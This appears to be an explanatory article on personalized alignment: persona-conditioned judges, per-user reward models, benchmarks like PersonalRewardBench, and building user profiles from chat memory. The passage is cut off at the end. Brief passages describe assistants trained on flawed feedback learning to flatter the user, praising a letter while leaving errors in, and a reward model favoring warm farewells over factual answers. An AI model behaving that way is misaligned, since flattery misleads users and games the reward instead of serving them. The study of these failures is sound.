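# Training assistants against language-model simulations of one user's judgments

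## Why and how a user's feedback is replaced by a simulation

Personalized alignment adjusts a language-model assistant to the tastes of its individual user. Two people can ask an assistant the same question and reasonably want different answers, one a sentence long and the other a page. A developer needs evidence about each user to learn which answer they want, but most users supply very little. Developers and researchers therefore simulate the user with a model that predicts, from whatever evidence exists, which answers that person would prefer. They then train or steer the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly.

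A simulated user stands in for a real user's feedback and takes one of two forms. A persona-conditioned judge is an ordinary language model prompted with a description of the person (a persona) and asked which of two answers that person would pick. A per-user reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and some of its parameters or inputs are fitted to that user's own choices. Both adapt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers first used on the pooled opinions of many people.

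### Training on other people's choices

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to every possible answer. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The assistant is a policy that, given a prompt *x*, writes an answer *y* with probability π(*y*|*x*). Training raises the probability of answers that receive a high reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but a chat answer has no score, so someone has to construct a reward before training.

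*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the model on about 10,000 example questions and answers, until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these picks to give each answer a score *r*(*x*, *y*). InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favor high-scoring answers.

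People supplied choices and the reward model has to output scores, so the recipe needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring answer *A* to answer *B* depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If *A* scores 1.2 and *B* scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability of choosing *A* is about 0.69. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose *A* and 1.17 if they chose *B*, which would also produce a larger correction to the scores. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

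A reward model is reliable, at best, for answers resembling those that people compared. A policy that chases the score without restraint will wander away from them, into a region where a higher score no longer goes with a better answer (overoptimization). The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

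The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π/π<sub>ref</sub> over the answers that the policy now writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 0.23. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the starting model.

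A cheaper way to get judgments is to ask a language model for them. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation that helped popularize the practice. The prompt contains the user's question and both answers, with instructions to judge impartially, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the answers' order and length, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. This method needs no comparisons for training, but Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models. Personalizing the method only requires changing the prompt to instruct the judge to choose as one particular person would.

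### What a pooled reward model loses

A global reward model is trained on everybody's pooled comparisons, with no information about who made which. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the result serves an average user who may not exist. In her example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices scores the direct answer about 0.4 higher, the difference that corresponds to a probability of 0.6. Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever scores higher, and only the drift penalty holds it back, so a 60/40 split among people can become a nearly uniform habit in the assistant.

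Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, most obviously the person's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context, such as judgments pooled from many people, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to represent any scoring, so real reward models will follow the rule only roughly.

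Borda count can give the top score to one answer when most people prefer another. Suppose a prompt has three answers: a blunt line, a short answer with one caveat, and a long discussion. Suppose also that 60% of people rank them in that order, while the other 40% rank the caveated answer first, the discussion second and the blunt line last. Then 60% of people prefer the blunt line to each of the other answers, so its average is 60%. Only 40% prefer the caveated answer to the blunt line, but everyone prefers it to the discussion, so it averages 70% and gets the top score.

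A comparison also records only which answer won, not how strongly the user preferred it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. If 80% of users gain one unit of benefit from the omission and 20% lose ten, the average user is 1.2 units worse off, yet 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities among the failures to expect from RLHF for these reasons, but notes that a chatbot's possible answers are not a fixed list like the candidates in an election.

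None of this proves that a personalized reward model will do better in practice. Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, one that helps users with minority tastes without making other users worse off. But *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes the empirical case as mixed, because in some studies models with no personal component match or beat the personalized ones. Pooling feedback ignores differences between individuals, but it provides much more data.

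### Why one user's own choices are too few

The whole recipe cannot be rerun for each user on that user's comparisons alone, because one user provides too few. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons by real users. The comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers. The median user has 7 comparisons in the Chatbot Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part. Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant that Lambert describes, used about a million.

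Even these medians overstate how much feedback a typical user gives, because the benchmark leaves out anyone with fewer than five comparisons. The Chatbot Arena data it starts from contain 33,000 conversations by 13,383 people, about two and a half each. The PRISM median also overstates how much can be learned about each user, because participants rated several answers at each turn and the benchmark counts every pair of them. The median of 22 comparisons comes from five conversations, often with several comparisons on one topic.

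People who use an assistant for work rate it even less often. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, for nine weeks. They exchanged roughly 36,000 turns with it and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 (0.6%), which is about one rating for every two users. Each rating judged a single answer without comparing it with an alternative.

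With so few choices to learn from, a model fitted to one person from scratch will mistake coincidences for preferences. Seven comparisons can come out in 128 different ways, so among 128 unrelated yes-or-no theories of a person's taste, one on average will fit all seven by luck. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *One Adapts to Any* that a separate model for each user overfits, while a single shared model misses what is individual. Most methods for building per-user reward models compromise by combining a large part learned from all users with a small part specific to each user.

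Developers simulate a user's feedback partly because real feedback is scarce, and partly because reinforcement learning needs judgments of answers that did not exist when the user gave feedback. The policy keeps changing during training, and each new version writes new answers to score. A person who rated one answer a minute would need more than 500 hours to rate one answer to each of the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last training step. A simulation can do this overnight, at any stage of training, and developers can simulate as many users as their computing power allows.

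### An invented user

An example makes the difficulty easier to see. Ruta is invented. She is 52 and teaches chemistry at a secondary school in Kaunas, Lithuania. Since she is fictional, her tastes can be laid down exactly:

- She likes short answers in plain prose, without headings or lists.
- Where the evidence is mixed she wants the answer to tell her so, even if that makes it longer.
- She wants to hear about her own mistakes, without cushioning.

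The developer of her assistant sees none of this. The developer has seven recorded comparisons, the Chatbot Arena median.

| | Ruta's prompt | The answer she chose | The answer she rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How can I sleep better? | Two plain sentences | A page of headings and lists |
| 2 | I speak to forty parents tomorrow and I'm nervous. | Three lines of brisk advice | The same advice after a paragraph of sympathy |
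| 3 | Does magnesium help with leg cramps? | A paragraph on how uncertain the evidence is | "Yes, take it daily." |
| 4 | What does this pension letter mean? | A short paragraph | A long commentary under headings |
| 5 | Which of these two kettles should I buy? | One sentence naming a kettle | A table of advantages and drawbacks |
| 6 | Explain titration for fifteen-year-olds. | One paragraph | A long numbered list with emojis |
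| 7 | Is this letter to parents ready to send? | "Yes, it is clear and friendly." | A longer answer pointing out that the weekday and the date do not match |

Ruta's choice in comparison 7 was a mistake. She was in a hurry, liked the compliment and didn't finish reading the other answer. She would have chosen the other answer if she had read it all.

Ruta's real tastes explain every choice except the seventh. A much cruder theory, that she always takes the shorter answer, explains every choice except the third, so the table gives no reason to prefer the true theory. Ryan and colleagues call this problem "preference attribution": a choice shows which answer the user preferred, but not whether content or presentation was the reason. In comparisons 1, 4, 5 and 6, the chosen answer is both shorter and free of lists or tables, so those four choices don't show whether Ruta dislikes length or formatting.

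### From the evidence to the person and back

Personalization by simulation is a chain of steps that begins and ends with the same person:

evidence about the user → simulated user → score → changed assistant → real user

The evidence may be comparisons like Ruta's, her chat history, a form she filled in, or only her age and country. The developer uses it to build the simulated user, which then scores candidate answers. The scores can be used to train the assistant or, at less expense, to improve its answers without changing its parameters. In best-of-*n*, the assistant writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. In reward-guided decoding, the score adjusts the choice of each token. Any of these methods may fail to give Ruta better answers than she got before.

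Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found, in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, that a reward model's accuracy at ranking finished answers only weakly predicted how well the policy it steered would rank the same answers. They point out that researchers have mostly measured the reward model's accuracy and assumed that the assistant's behaviour would follow. They argue that anyone who proposes a personalized reward model should also test what the assistant writes with it.

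What Ruta would approve, what she was recorded choosing, and what the simulation outputs are easy to confuse, so Ryan and colleagues give each its own notation. A hidden function *R<sub>u</sub>* gives the value that user *u* attaches to each answer, a set *D<sub>u</sub>* holds the recorded comparisons, and an estimate *R̂<sub>u</sub>* is the simulated user fitted to those comparisons.

Nobody observes *R<sub>u</sub>* directly. The closest measure is a first-person judgment, in which users rate answers personalized for them. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that personalized answers should ideally be judged this way. The reward models trained for that study reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. But the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so the models' errors cannot fully explain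 the low correlation.

The record *D<sub>u</sub>* misrepresents what the user approves of whenever something other than their considered view causes a choice. Ryan and colleagues' formulation treats each choice as showing which answer has the higher value. Bradley-Terry allows for chance errors, but Ruta's slip has a cause, and a reward model can learn it. Something similar happened at Meta with data pooled from many users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on a million conversations with its assistant, a tenth of which had a "love" reaction from the user. The answers it scored highly were often warm farewells, and it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The reactions were real, but a model trained to predict them learns when people press the button, which may not be when they think an answer is good.

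Most tests of a simulated user measure agreement, the share of comparisons on which the simulation picks what the real user picked. Random guessing averages 50% when ties are left out. Agreement compares *R̂<sub>u</sub>* with *D<sub>u</sub>*, not with *R<sub>u</sub>*. A simulation that captured Ruta's tastes perfectly would score 86% on her seven comparisons, the same as the rule "always the shorter answer". To score 100%, a simulation would have to reproduce her slip, and an assistant trained to score well with it could learn to praise her letters and leave the wrong dates in.

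## Language models asked to judge as one particular user

A developer can make a persona-conditioned judge by prompting an existing language model, without further training. The prompt is the model's only source of information about Ruta, so what the developer includes in it limits how good the simulation can be.

### The prompt and the verdict

Suppose Ruta asks whether to take vitamin D in winter. One candidate answer is "Yes, take it daily." The other is a paragraph on how mixed the evidence is. The judge's prompt could contain:

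- an instruction to choose the answer that this user is more likely to prefer
- a persona, such as "a chemistry teacher who likes short answers in plain prose"
- a few of her past comparisons, each with the question, both answers and her choice
- the new question and its two candidate answers
- the format of the verdict

Given only that persona, the judge may well wrongly pick the one-line answer. The magnesium comparison in Ruta's record would be evidence against that choice, if the developer included it.

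Ryan and colleagues published the prompts for several such judges. In the simplest, they give the model only the conversation and the two answers. They instruct it to make one to three guesses about the person's tastes and then write "First" or "Second", and software extracts that word. In the personalized version, they add a persona and past comparisons, and tell the model that it is a reward model for this user.

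They also tried a prompt by Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) that gives only demographic facts about the user: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, religion, and countries of birth and residence. The model answers A or B and rates its certainty from 1 to 100, so a developer can set aside the least certain verdicts. Ruta's profile would include her age, job and country, but nothing about lists or caveats.

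*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one or a few texts that a person has written and scores an answer by how closely its style resembles them. In most of its training pairs, the "preferred" text was another piece by the same author or a copy with up to six words replaced by synonyms, and the "rejected" text was by a different author or a language model. Nobody chose between the two, so the judge learns to recognize a writing style, and Ruta may not want answers that sound like her own emails.

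People are often indifferent between two answers, so the design must also specify how to handle ties. Ryan and colleagues used prompts that force a choice, so they removed near-ties from the test data. PRISM participants rated answers on a scale up to 100, and the benchmark leaves out pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10 points. But a judge in use will be given such pairs, and with a forced-choice prompt it will pick one of two answers that Ruta finds equally good. The prompt could instead allow a neutral verdict, or the judge could score each answer separately, so that two answers can receive the same score.

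### Reasons guessed from past choices

Ruta's record shows what she chose but not why. SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues introduced together with PersonalRewardBench, uses a language model to guess the reasons and builds a prompt from the guesses that work. It has three steps:

1. **Guess reasons.** The model sees a past question and its two answers, with no information about the user. It explains which answer the user might have preferred and makes a prediction. SynthesizeMe keeps the explanation if the prediction was right and discards it otherwise. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's comparisons, then keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user.
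2. **Write a persona.** The model turns those comparisons and explanations into a short description of the user.
3. **Select examples.** With the persona in the prompt, the model goes through the past comparisons again, in ten more trials. The set of examples that best predicts the held-out choices goes into the final prompt, next to the persona.

The checks in this procedure are weak when the user has supplied few comparisons. Ryan and colleagues ordered each user's comparisons by time and used the first half to guess reasons, the next fifth to check them, and the rest for the final test. A user with seven comparisons would have roughly four for guessing, one for checking and two for the final test.

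For Ruta, the only check would be the comparison about kettles, which cannot show whether she prefers short answers or dislikes tables. Random guessing would pass a check of one comparison half the time, and SynthesizeMe makes ten attempts. The final test would consist of the titration lesson and the letter with the wrong date. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would get both right, while a judge with an accurate description of Ruta would get only one right.

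The first step also favours ordinary tastes. If a model that knows nothing about the user keeps predicting a choice wrongly, SynthesizeMe never obtains a reason for that choice, and these are likely to be the user's most unusual choices. The final prompt has room for four examples without reasons, which can include some of them.

The instruction for writing personas can also distort them. Ryan and colleagues produced theirs with an automatic optimizer, which rewords a prompt many times and keeps the wording that works best. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the result was an instruction to imagine being a detective on a case full of eerie events. The instruction for the larger Llama 3.3 70B mentions art, social justice and the user's pessimism, which seem to come from particular people in the training data.

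That instruction also mentions contemporary approaches and positive change. Both appear in the persona that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a PRISM participant who had chatted about recipes, a television series and organized religion, so some of that persona probably comes from the instruction rather than from the participant.

### Examples helped and the persona did not

To see which part of the prompt matters, Ryan and colleagues left parts out and measured agreement with the real users. These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, with 95% confidence intervals:

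| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
| Demographics | not available | 53.9% ± 1.2 |
| Persona alone | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 53.8% ± 1.3 |
| Examples alone | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.8% ± 1.3 |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.0% ± 1.3 |

On Chatbot Arena, the judge given only a persona did worse than the judge given no information, but the drop could be chance because the margins of error are about 4 points. Examples of the user's past choices raised agreement by 5.3 points, and adding the persona to them changed nothing. The pattern is the same on PRISM, which has more data and narrower margins. With this model, the whole measured gain came from the past choices. The persona could still raise agreement on Chatbot Arena by a point or two, which would be too small to show up in these figures.

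The persona may repeat what the examples already contain. The examples include the model's guessed explanations, so a remark such as "this user wants brevity" can reach the judge without a persona. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B seemed to benefit from a persona on Chatbot Arena. Examples alone raised its score from 53.7% to 55.1%, while examples plus a persona, written with an instruction optimized on the 70B model, raised it to 61.6%. Perhaps a weaker model needs the pattern spelled out, but the evidence is weak, since the same two prompts gave 54.9% and 55.2% on PRISM.

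The personas may also be too general to help. PRISM participants had stated in a sentence or two what they wanted from a language model. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether each persona from the 70B model matched its participant's statement. It classified 56% as matches, compared with 46–47% when the personas were paired with random participants. Personas of the same person also differed between models. For one participant, Llama 3.3 70B's persona included a taste for detailed information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's included a dislike of verbose explanations. Training an assistant on the first persona would push it toward longer answers, and training it on the second would push it toward shorter ones.

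More examples help, at least when they cover different topics. On Chatbot Arena, agreement rose by about 0.8 points per additional comparison as the number of comparisons increased from 2 to 15. On PRISM it did not rise in the same way, probably because several of a participant's comparisons often come from one conversation.

Using a better model can matter more than giving the model information about the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with Chatbot Arena users 68.1% of the time with no information about them, and SynthesizeMe lowered that to 66.4% in a single run. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the model on the public Chatbot Arena data. SynthesizeMe raised agreement in 12 of 14 cases across seven models outside the Llama family and both datasets, mostly by one to three percentage points.

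### Examples with the person's own reasons

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked people for their reasons instead of guessing them. In the study, 32 professional annotators read conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two possible answers. They chose the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmless one in the other, and could choose neutral in both. Each task had 21 annotators making 100 judgments each, for a total of 4,200 judgments across both tasks.

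The interface logged every click, scroll, pause and mouse movement. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud. They were judging answers to other people's questions, and users may react differently to answers to their own.

PersonaJudge splits each simulated judgment into two rounds. In the first, the prompt contains past judgments by the same annotator, labelled only "preference" or "no preference", and the model decides whether the annotator would take a side on the new pair. If it decides yes, a second prompt shows only judgments in which the annotator took a side, and the model picks an answer. The result is A, B or neutral, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

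He and colleagues tested 64 configurations, combining four models, four numbers of examples (one, two, four or eight) and four kinds of example. The examples contained the judgments alone, or with spoken reasons, telemetry or both. In this table, "most frequent label" means always guessing the verdict that the annotator gives most often.

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
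| Always the annotator's most frequent label | about 50% | about 47% |
| No examples, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| With examples, average of 64 configurations | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight examples with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The largest gain among the 64 configurations tested is 9.9 points, on harmlessness, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even in that configuration, the simulation is wrong about four judgments in ten. When He and colleagues corrected for the number of configurations tested, only three beat the same model without examples on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

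Spoken reasons were the most useful addition. Averaged over models and numbers of examples, they raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Telemetry lowered accuracy to 45.7% and 49.2%, respectively, and also lowered it when the prompt already contained reasons. A long list of mouse events gives little information about why someone preferred an answer. He et al. note that a summary, such as the time spent on each answer, might work better than their raw log.

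Collecting the reasons takes time, though. The annotators spent about a minute on each judgment and another five explaining it. Ruta, who didn't finish reading an answer about her own letter, is unlikely to spend five minutes explaining why.

Examples could help just by showing the model what the task looks like. To rule this out, He and colleagues compared each simulation with predictions made from other annotators' examples. Predictions from the person's own examples scored 47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness, compared with 45.0% and 47.1% from other annotators' examples. On harmlessness, there was no advantage with one example, but an advantage of about four points with eight. This is good evidence that the model picks up something specific to the person, but the effect is small.

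A model given examples may partly be learning how often a person chooses neutral. The annotators chose neutral in 44% of harmlessness judgments and 31% of helpfulness judgments. Without examples, the models chose it in at most 4%, so they misjudged nearly all the cases that annotators had marked neutral. With examples, they chose it in 10–20%.

That is still too few, and the prompt design may be partly why. Where possible, He and colleagues filled the first prompt with equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral judgments, so it did not show how often the annotator chose neutral. Always predicting an annotator's most frequent label did about as well as the average configuration, with no significant difference on either task.

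The averages also hide large differences between people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched one annotator on 18% of harmlessness judgments without examples and on 63% with them, averaged over all kinds and numbers of examples. For another annotator, examples lowered accuracy from 60% to 49%. Annotators who often chose neutral were harder to simulate, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral verdicts and accuracy was −0.89. Annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues were also harder to simulate (correlations of −0.68 on helpfulness and −0.46 on harmlessness), and a general judge already serves these people badly.

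He and colleagues looked separately at judgments in which an annotator disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. The simulations matched 37% of these on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Always predicting the majority view would score zero here, but random guessing would score 33%, so this is weaker evidence of individual simulation than the test with other people's examples.

### Criteria for each situation

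A single persona can't easily capture tastes that depend on the question. Ruta, for example, wants one sentence about kettles but a paragraph about magnesium. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes a new persona for each situation, derives weighted scoring criteria from it, and scores each answer against them.

For the vitamin D question, it might give honesty about the evidence a weight of 0.6, plain prose 0.25 and brevity 0.15. If "Yes, take it daily." earns 1, 10 and 10 points on these criteria, its weighted score is 4.6, while a careful paragraph that earns 9, 8 and 5 scores 8.15. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which might suit the kettle question, the short answer would score higher, at 9.1 to 6.0.

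P-GenRM learns to judge as a particular user in three stages. First, OpenAI's o3 model writes evaluations based on users' past choices and stated preferences, and a Llama model learns to imitate a filtered set of them. The Llama model then goes through reinforcement learning with only a limited history in its prompt. It receives 1 point for scoring the chosen answer above the rejected one, plus half of a grade between 0 and 1, so a wrong ranking can still receive up to 0.5. Another language model assigns the grade based on how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences, or invented ones where necessary. In the third stage, the pairs are harder and the reward no longer includes the grade.

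In use, P-GenRM can evaluate an answer several times and borrow from similar users. Zhang and colleagues sorted users into 50 groups by the similarity of their inferred preferences. For a new question, the model produces *m* evaluations from the user's own history and *n* from the histories of the most similar users in the group, and adds the two averages:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}}(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}(y)$$

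The similar users' evaluations together count as much as the user's own. If Ruta's evaluations average 6 for a short answer and 7 for a long one, while those of similar users average 8 and 5, the short answer wins by 14 to 12.

On PersonalRewardBench, Zhang and colleagues report these results for models built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
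| Global reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe prompts | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 own evaluations | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| P-GenRM, 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Even the global reward model beats the prompted judge by more than 10 points on both datasets, so most of the gap between a prompted judge and P-GenRM may come from learning what visitors to these sites generally like. P-GenRM's gain over earlier methods is smaller. On Chatbot Arena, its lead over the best earlier method is 2.9 points with a single evaluation, which could be chance because Zhang and colleagues give standard errors of nearly 2 points. Its 2-point lead over the global reward model on PRISM is more convincing because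 the standard errors there are about 0.6.

The last row is the strongest evidence that the user's own history matters. With only similar users' histories, P-GenRM scores 5.8 points lower on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 points lower on PRISM than with one evaluation from the user's own history. Including eight similar users gives better results than 16 evaluations from the user's own history, but including 16 gives worse results than a single evaluation.

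Zhang and colleagues also compared their scheme with SynthesizeMe as prompts for o3, without further training. On Chatbot Arena, o3 scored 67.7% with SynthesizeMe and 69.1% with the situation-specific criteria. On PRISM, it scored 58.5% and 63.9%. Only the PRISM difference is clearly larger than the errors. But their scheme can also use preferences that PRISM participants wrote down, so the situation-specific persona may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller test on PRISM, o3 scored 62.4% with no user information, 64.0% with an inferred persona, and 66.2% when the prompt also contained the participants' own statements and ratings of what mattered to them.

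### Judging token by token

A judge can also intervene while the assistant is still writing. *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to PersonaJudge, uses one model with two prompts, each describing a different preference. The model drafts a few tokens under the drafting prompt, then computes each token's probability under the judging prompt. It keeps a token that is at least as probable under the judging prompt as under the drafting prompt. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to its judging probability divided by its drafting probability, so a token with probability 0.4 under the drafting prompt and 0.1 under the judging prompt is kept a quarter of the time. After a rejection, the model draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the judging prompt than under the drafting prompt.

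This rule comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by letting a small one write drafts. It is designed to leave the large model's output probabilities unchanged, and the *Persona-judge* paper includes a proof that the same holds here. While the roles stay fixed, only the judging prompt's preference therefore affects the text. Both preferences shape the answer only because the prompts swap roles after each round. The tests used general preferences such as "helpful" and "creative", with reward models and GPT-4 as judges, so whether the method would suit any particular person is still unknown.

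## Building the user's profile from chat history and memory

Ruta has made only seven comparisons, but she may have sent her assistant hundreds of messages. A developer can turn those messages into a profile and put the relevant part of it into the judge's prompt. The process has four steps:

1. A language model reads past conversations and lists statements about the user, such as "prefers short answers". These are the user's attributes.
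2. Software merges attributes that repeat one another and stores the rest.
3. When a new request arrives, a model or a search tool selects the attributes that bear on it.
4. The selected attributes go into the prompt of the assistant, the judge or both.

An early error is hard to catch later, because the later steps usually work from the stored attributes without the conversations behind them.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

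Commercial assistants already keep profiles of this kind. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions written by the user. The older version of the feature keeps an explicit list of separate memories, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary, and ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to each response.

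Users can read and correct a summary of ChatGPT's memory, but the summary omits some of the information ChatGPT can use. The list of sources shown under an answer may also be incomplete, so a user who checks both could still miss an error that affects the answers.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a different design, in which Claude saves individual topics during the conversation. An earlier version rewrote a single summary every 24 hours. Claude can also search old chats for passages related to a request. Users can read, edit or delete each topic. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics, so a judge relying on this memory might have no record of a user's illness, even when the question was medical.

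Both companies describe memory as information for the assistant that writes the answers, and neither page mentions a simulated judge or a per-user reward. But a developer could give the same text to a judge, and errors in that text would then affect what the assistant learns as well as what it writes.

Users ask for few of these memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analyzed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained under European data protection law and donated to researchers. Of the roughly 2,000 saved memories in these histories, the participants had initiated 84 (4.1%), and ChatGPT had saved the rest unprompted.

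### What goes wrong in extraction

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compared extraction from real and synthetic conversations. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. WildChat has no user accounts, so the study treated all conversations from one IP address as one person's, which could combine several members of a household.

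Llama 3.3 70B read the conversations and listed the user's attributes, each with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. It was instructed to use only the user's messages as evidence. Software dropped attributes with a confidence below 0.4 and converted the rest into vectors that represent their meaning. It then grouped attributes at a similarity threshold of 0.7 and kept the most central one from each group. This threshold left almost no duplicates but occasionally caused two different attributes to be merged.

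Three paid annotators compared 1,983 attributes of 47 real and 30 synthetic users with the conversations they came from. The annotators marked an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations as uncertain or wrong, compared with those from synthetic conversations. A likely reason is that the author of a synthetic conversation deliberately includes the user's preferences, while real users mostly just want something done.

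GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had marked uncertain or wrong by the likely cause:

| Cause | Share | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | 53.9% | "Is learning French", from one translation request |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt does not support the attribute |
| Task content mistaken for facts about the user | 16.1% | "Has five years of marketing experience", from a fictional cover letter |
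| No meaning outside the task | 6.0% | The attribute describes the immediate task or document |
| Other | 3.7% | |

The extraction prompt probably contributed to the overgeneralization. It told the model to be exhaustive and encouraged it to infer from hints. Its confidence scale defined 0.3 to 0.59 as "weakly implied or uncertain", so the cut-off of 0.4 let many weak guesses through. A stricter prompt might produce fewer errors but miss more real preferences.

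The annotators could judge only whether a conversation supported an attribute, because they could not ask the users themselves. The person who wanted a French translation, for example, may in fact be learning French.

Extraction can also miss information. *MemTrace* (2026) analysed errors in Mem0, a memory system for language-model assistants. Mem0 sometimes extracted nothing when the user had stated a lasting preference, and sometimes kept a fact but dropped the date. A verifier that checks extracted attributes cannot find these omissions, because it never receives the missing information.

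*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested a way to correct false attributes. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the annotators' verdicts so that it could check each attribute against its supporting excerpt. If the support looks too weak, RoBERTa flags the attribute, and the extraction model must revise or remove it. On 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

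The verifier caught 93% of the bad attributes in its own test, while GPT-5.4 caught 48% when given the annotators' instructions. With a prompt that described the common errors, GPT-5.4 caught 97%, but more than half of the attributes it flagged were fine. About 40% of the trained verifier's flags were also false alarms. These false alarms matter less if the extraction model only softens the wording in response. But the extraction model can also pass the verifier by writing attributes that are accurate but uninformative. For example, "once asked for a French translation" is true but nearly useless to a judge.

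### Selecting what matters for a new request

Most true attributes of a user are irrelevant to most requests. To measure how well models identify the relevant ones, the same study paired attributes of the 47 real users with 41 new prompts, making 3,969 pairs. Three annotators and five language models decided whether each attribute should affect the answer in any way, including its tone or level of detail. The annotators marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, and the models marked 40–60%.

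The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

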